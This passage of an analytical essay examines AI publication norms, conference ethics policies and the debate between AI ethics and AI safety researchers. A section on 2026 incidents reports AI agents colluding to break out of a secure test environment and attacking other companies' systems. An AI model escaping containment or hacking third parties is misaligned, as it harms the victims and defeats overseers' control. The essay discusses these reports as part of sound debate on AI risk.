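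Whoever decides which research is too dangerous to publish could use that power to suppress work by marginalised researchers. The institute proposed an appeals process with a second screening committee, and a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. The list would help outsiders spot bias, but it would also show people with bad intentions which research the experts considered most dangerous, and why. The Partnership on AI noted that published discussions of risk could likewise serve as a "roadmap" for malicious users, and suggested redacting parts of them. A list open only to auditors might have been a workable compromise.

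A company could protect its commercial interests by withholding embarrassing findings about its model and calling this responsible release. The authors described this danger clearly but gave no direct answer to it. The public list of rejections would not help, because a company that keeps its findings to itself never submits them to a journal. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that outsiders can hardly distinguish real concern about harm from the protection of trade secrets. It suggested that researchers disclose their funding and any corporate edits to their papers, but this didn't solve the problem either.

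The report concluded by suggesting work with the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, and more emphasis on how people use AI after its release. It cited Canadian standards that govern applications of AI instead of publications about it. That approach would cover companies that never submit a paper, but the report gave it only a few sentences.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

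The Partnership on AI published its white paper, which also made six recommendations, on 6 May 2021. It asked individual researchers to report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power it used, and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. It asked research leaders to review possible harms early and to commend people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to judge how thoroughly authors had considered the consequences, and to set up a separate process for papers that might be too dangerous to publish in full.

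The separate process is the biggest difference from MAIEI's plan. In the Partnership's version, ordinary reviewers assess only the quality of an author's discussion. A multidisciplinary group then decides what to do about a risky paper, and it can suggest removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership feared that authors would hide serious risks if admitting them could get a paper rejected. MAIEI's plan is vulnerable to this because authors would have to write an impact statement for the same reviewers who score the risks, so the more risks they disclosed, the more the reviewers would have to score.

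There is little evidence that the MAIEI report shaped the white paper. A footnote lists the joint workshop as one of several events and links to the report, but the acknowledgements do not name Gupta, Lanteigne or Heath. Both organisations wanted peer reviewers to consider consequences, but the Partnership traced its version to a 2018 proposal from a group of computer scientists.

### What conferences require now

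NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the new checklist, authors stated whether they had described their work's limitations and considered its possible harms, and they could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. Unlike the old statement, any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, which the conference raised from eight pages to nine. Authors therefore had to choose between discussing harms and describing more of their results.

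The checklist is still compulsory in 2026, and a separate impact section is still optional. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS also bars research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal and tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Authors can now submit a paper under the heading "Negative Results", which is close to what MAIEI wanted from its extra pages. They can also choose to make their rejected papers public, a much weaker measure than MAIEI's compulsory list.

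ICML, another leading machine learning conference, does require an impact statement in 2026, but authors whose work raises only familiar issues may copy a stock sentence that mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is very close to the "ethics stamp" that Gupta, Lanteigne and Heath feared. ICML's *Research Ethics* policy also does not require authors to fully address speculative risks from general-purpose methods. That saves authors from guesswork but leaves out many of the rare, severe outcomes that are hardest to foresee.

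Other conferences have different policies. ICLR, whose code of ethics the MAIEI report praised, makes its ethics statement optional for 2027. In language research, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers would appear with their completed checklists, so readers can see the authors' answers.

At NeurIPS and ICML, reviewers flag worrying papers and an ethics committee comments on them. Neither conference describes a numerical risk score in its ethics review. One worried reviewer can therefore get a paper examined, which avoids the averaging problem. The committee cannot reject papers, and the programme chairs reject them on ethical grounds only in extreme cases.

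These rules apply only to work that researchers submit. In 2021 the Partnership on AI found that some companies reviewed their research internally but rarely published the details. Leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have since published safety frameworks that make a model's release depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies write these frameworks and judge their own models against them, so the worry about commercial interests still applies.

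## The 2021 essay on AI's hidden side, and the AI safety debate

Heath's last signed piece in the State of AI Ethics reports is "Creating a Better Digital World Means Exposing the Physical One", a short essay in Volume 4 (April 2021). It introduces "Outside the Boxes", a chapter on miscellaneous subjects. Heath wrote the essay with Shannon Egan, a research intern at the institute who was training as a theoretical physicist, and Muriam Fancy, the institute's network engagement manager. The text doesn't show who wrote which part.

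### The illusion of "magic"

Egan, Fancy and Heath begin with the benefits of putting so much human knowledge and culture online. They then argue that digital services look like magic to their users, and that this illusion leaves the digital world open to exploitation and misuse. Many people don't know about the undersea cables and server farms that carry their photos and emails. Egan, Fancy and Heath are more concerned about the hidden human labour behind AI. They quote Nazelie Doghramadjian, who wrote that companies design AI systems in a way that "purposely obscures" the people who make and run them.

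Physical limits also affect who gets online. In Kyrgyzstan, mountains make it hard to lay cables, so the local chapter of the Internet Society built the IlimBox, which works without an internet connection and stores 500 books, 250 videos and 4 million Wikipedia articles. According to the essay, developers should also consider, before they release a model, whether it works on messy real-world data and whether somebody could manipulate it. The essay cites Microsoft's "unadversarial examples" as one answer to messy data. The Microsoft team added patterns to objects to help a vision system recognise them, but the essay wrongly describes this as changing the training data.

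The three authors make their political argument near the end of the essay, where they quote an article saying that seven companies control most of the internet's traffic. Policymakers have begun to notice such problems but, the authors write, "continue to fail in their foresight to account for future harms from AI". The authors accept that different sectors need different rules, but argue that any policy must consider the power relations between developers and users and respect basic human rights.

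The chapter uses the idea of magic to connect subjects ranging from carbon footprints to vaccine misinformation, and the idea suits some better than others. It works well for labour, since customers cannot object to the treatment of workers they have never heard of. It explains less about concentrated ownership, because learning who owns a platform doesn't give users another one to move to.

The essay also doesn't explain how exposing the physical side of AI would lead anyone to repair it. Data centres have since provided a partial test. In May 2026 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed in its *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026): Call for Contributors* that AI's environmental harms had become visible in disputes over building permits, water and electricity. So far this visibility has led to local fights over scarce resources, which is some progress but well short of the repair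 that Egan, Fancy and Heath hoped for.

Their phrase "future harms" probably refers to nearer problems than the dangers that AI safety researchers study, since the surrounding passage is about facial recognition and other "conceivable consequences" of AI. The same chapter includes Gupta's summary of a paper on AI safety among the great powers, which the essay does not mention.

### What ethics and safety researchers disagree about

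Volume 4 gives a typical example of the harm that AI ethics researchers put first. Police in the United States held someone for 30 hours because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The victims of such mistakes are real people, often with little power to contest them, and researchers can investigate the cause. For instance, they might audit a hiring system for bias by sending it CVs that differ in only one attribute and comparing the results. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades project found that commercial facial recognition was biased against women and people with darker skin. Companies can correct faults like this now, and regulators can require them to.

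Critics of AI safety argue that money and attention should go to people whom AI is already hurting, because the risk of extinction can't be audited. They add that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies building them and makes those companies look like the only ones qualified to manage the danger.

The case for putting safety first is that human extinction would be a far larger harm than others from AI, and it could not be undone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports his personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance equals 800 million deaths in expectation, and even a chance of one in a thousand equals 8 million. Those killed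 in an extinction would include everyone ethics researchers want to protect. After a wrongful arrest, a court can compensate the person and engineers can fix the system, but no one could learn from an extinction. Governments that wait for the kind of evidence an audit provides may therefore act too late.

Ethics researchers can reply that nobody can check the probability used in this calculation. If any guessed probability may be multiplied by 8 billion, speculative harms will always outrank documented ones, and whoever guesses highest will set the priorities. Safety researchers can answer that ignoring the risk amounts to guessing that its probability is close to zero, and that this guess also needs defending.

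I think both replies are sound, and together they suggest that the size of the estimate matters less than whether new evidence could change it. A claim that AI systems will escape human control is easier to take seriously if it predicts smaller failures along the way that researchers can look for.

The complaint about company influence is a separate issue. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work, has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He clearly regards the technology as dangerous, and wants humanists to lead the opposition to it instead. A conflict of interest is a good reason to seek independent evidence about the risk, but it doesn't make the risk smaller.

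### How far apart the research is

AI ethics and AI safety look more separate in public argument than in their papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so its papers came from an earlier collection and from laboratories and individual researchers.

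Ethics papers used words such as "injustice" and "recourse", while safety papers used the language of catastrophic risks and technical attacks. But the safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems, including poor modelling choices and unreliable benchmarks, so the safety field is not concerned only with extinction.

Both fields also studied weak governance, malicious use and the difficulty of explaining what a model does, though often for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want a bank to give rejected applicants explanations they can act on. A safety researcher may want to examine a model's internal workings to monitor and control it. The two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper.

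There are reasons to be cautious about that trend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may have made scientific prose more uniform, which would raise the similarity scores even if the fields' views had not moved closer. Also, only one of the two categorized the papers, using just titles and abstracts. They recommend that the fields work on shared problems, which they distinguish from merely appearing at the same events and avoiding the hard questions.

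### The incidents of 2026

Their data end in July 2025, and loss of control became a practical problem in the year that followed. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Several companies then disclosed their own failures.

*We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the main events. In July OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had worked together over several months to break out of a secure test environment, and had then attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive,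 Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing for the Center for AI Safety in *AISN #81*, reported that public attention to AI risk surged.

These incidents are the smaller failures that the safety argument predicts. Hugging Face was a real victim, so it is hard to keep calling loss of control imaginary. But the incidents were far less serious than extinction, and we cannot use them to judge whether Hubinger's 10% estimate is too high or too low. They also support a point that ethics researchers have made for years, because the companies ran the tests, failed to contain their own systems and then decided what to tell the public.

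Millar holds a research chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and AI at the University of Ottawa, according to PolCommTech's *Season 8 Episode 3* (2026). His reaction combines the two concerns. He treats the incidents as serious safety failures and finds the statements by Altman and Amodei full of contradictions.

Franzen, among others, still worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about AI killing everyone. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, writes that the publicity for Coxon's resignation appears to have been coordinated. Even if it was, that would be little evidence about the risk, since people can organise a campaign about a real danger.

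Vaast and Sieber (2026) had already asked in June, in *AI raises deep moral questions*, who makes the decisions. They wrote that AI systems and the companies behind them now make moral choices about border checks, mortgages and targets in war. Though they are critics of corporate power, they agree on this question, at least, with Chris Olah, a safety-minded co-founder of Anthropic. They quoted his statement at the Vatican that people who would leave AI to computer scientists like him "are mistaken".

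### Agreeing on policy for different reasons

Volume 4 had contributors from both sides of the dispute. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, introduced its chapter on ethical AI. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas summarised their paper on how people worried about "near-term" problems could cooperate with those worried about "long-term" ones.

Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. They recommend this when the available information cannot settle the theoretical dispute and a shared practical problem is urgent. As a precedent, they mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which some scholars explain this way. They also warn that if the two groups compete for policymakers' attention, governments may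 see both as interest groups and listen to neither.

Their list of possible joint projects includes publication norms, the subject of Heath's 2020 report with Gupta and Lanteigne. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher might both support a review of risky papers without agreeing on how to rank the risks. The first might want to stop software that claims to detect criminals from their faces, and the second might want to keep instructions for a biological weapon out of circulation.

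The main objection is that such agreements break easily, and Stix and Maas themselves say they may be "brittle" when conditions change. The disagreement also tends to return when people work out the details. Researchers on both sides might vote for a review process, but if it used the 2020 report's risk score, they would probably weight a rare catastrophe differently. An agreement could still get the review started, which may be quite valuable if there would otherwise be no review.

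The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's homepage lists the US AI Safety Institute's consortium among its partners, so an ethics organisation had found a practical reason to work with a safety body. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the aim of ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. An ethics group that had joined the consortium to reduce harm would have less reason to support the new aim.

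### Where Heath's texts stand

Heath's signed work is mostly on AI ethics. She wrote about people whom AI systems or platforms were already harming, and about who has the power to set the rules. In their essay, Heath, Egan and Fancy continue these themes by discussing hidden workers and demanding that policy consider power relations.

Some of her work touches on safety. The 2020 article with Gupta calls for AI that is "ethical, safe, and inclusive", but one adjective in a list is weak evidence. The publication report is better evidence because it discusses deliberate misuse and calls it critical to understand tail risks, though it was also joint work. Her work for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fits either AI ethics or AI safety, since people might oppose autonomous weapons to protect human rights or to keep humans in control of machines.

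Heath doesn't state a position on alignment, loss of control or existential risk in her signed texts for the institute, and none has come to light elsewhere. She may have given one in an interview or in later writing. Neither the gap in a few short texts from 2020 and 2021 nor a passage she once co-wrote on tail risks shows whether she shares these concerns.

### The institute's later position

The institute's recent volumes are evidence about its current editors and contributors, not about Heath. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Volume 7* (2025), Renjie Butalid wrote that AI governance is fundamentally about power, and asked whether smaller countries could keep their own standards while superpowers put dominance ahead of safety. Marianna Ganapini described "two opposing views", enthusiasm for AI's economic benefits and alarm about its social harms, which is a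 different disagreement from the one between ethics and safety. She worried that heavy use of AI could erode the abilities people need to use it well, for example if employees who delegate their thinking lose the skill to notice a system's mistakes.

The call for Volume 8 raised a similar fear, describing the risk as "ordinariness": people might hand over so many decisions, because the results are convenient, that they stop noticing the terms. This is a gradual loss of control without any rebellion by machines. It resembles the accumulating, system-wide risks that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found in many safety papers, and it may be the nearest the institute has come to the safety field's central worry. The draft outline also proposed an essay called "What Happened to AI Safety?", about governments and companies that cut the budgets of safety bodies or used those bodies for political and commercial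 ends.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 8)* (2026) states that its contributors' views are not necessarily the institute's. Its chapters, listed in AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), cover topics including military AI, data centres, and the accountability of AI agents that act at speed. None of the chapter titles mentions AI safety or existential risk, though the essays inside may discuss them. Butalid told AIhub that safeguards must work in practice and that the people affected need real authority to challenge decisions. A safety researcher could agree with all of this, but would probably add that some failures might leave nobody able to challenge decisions.
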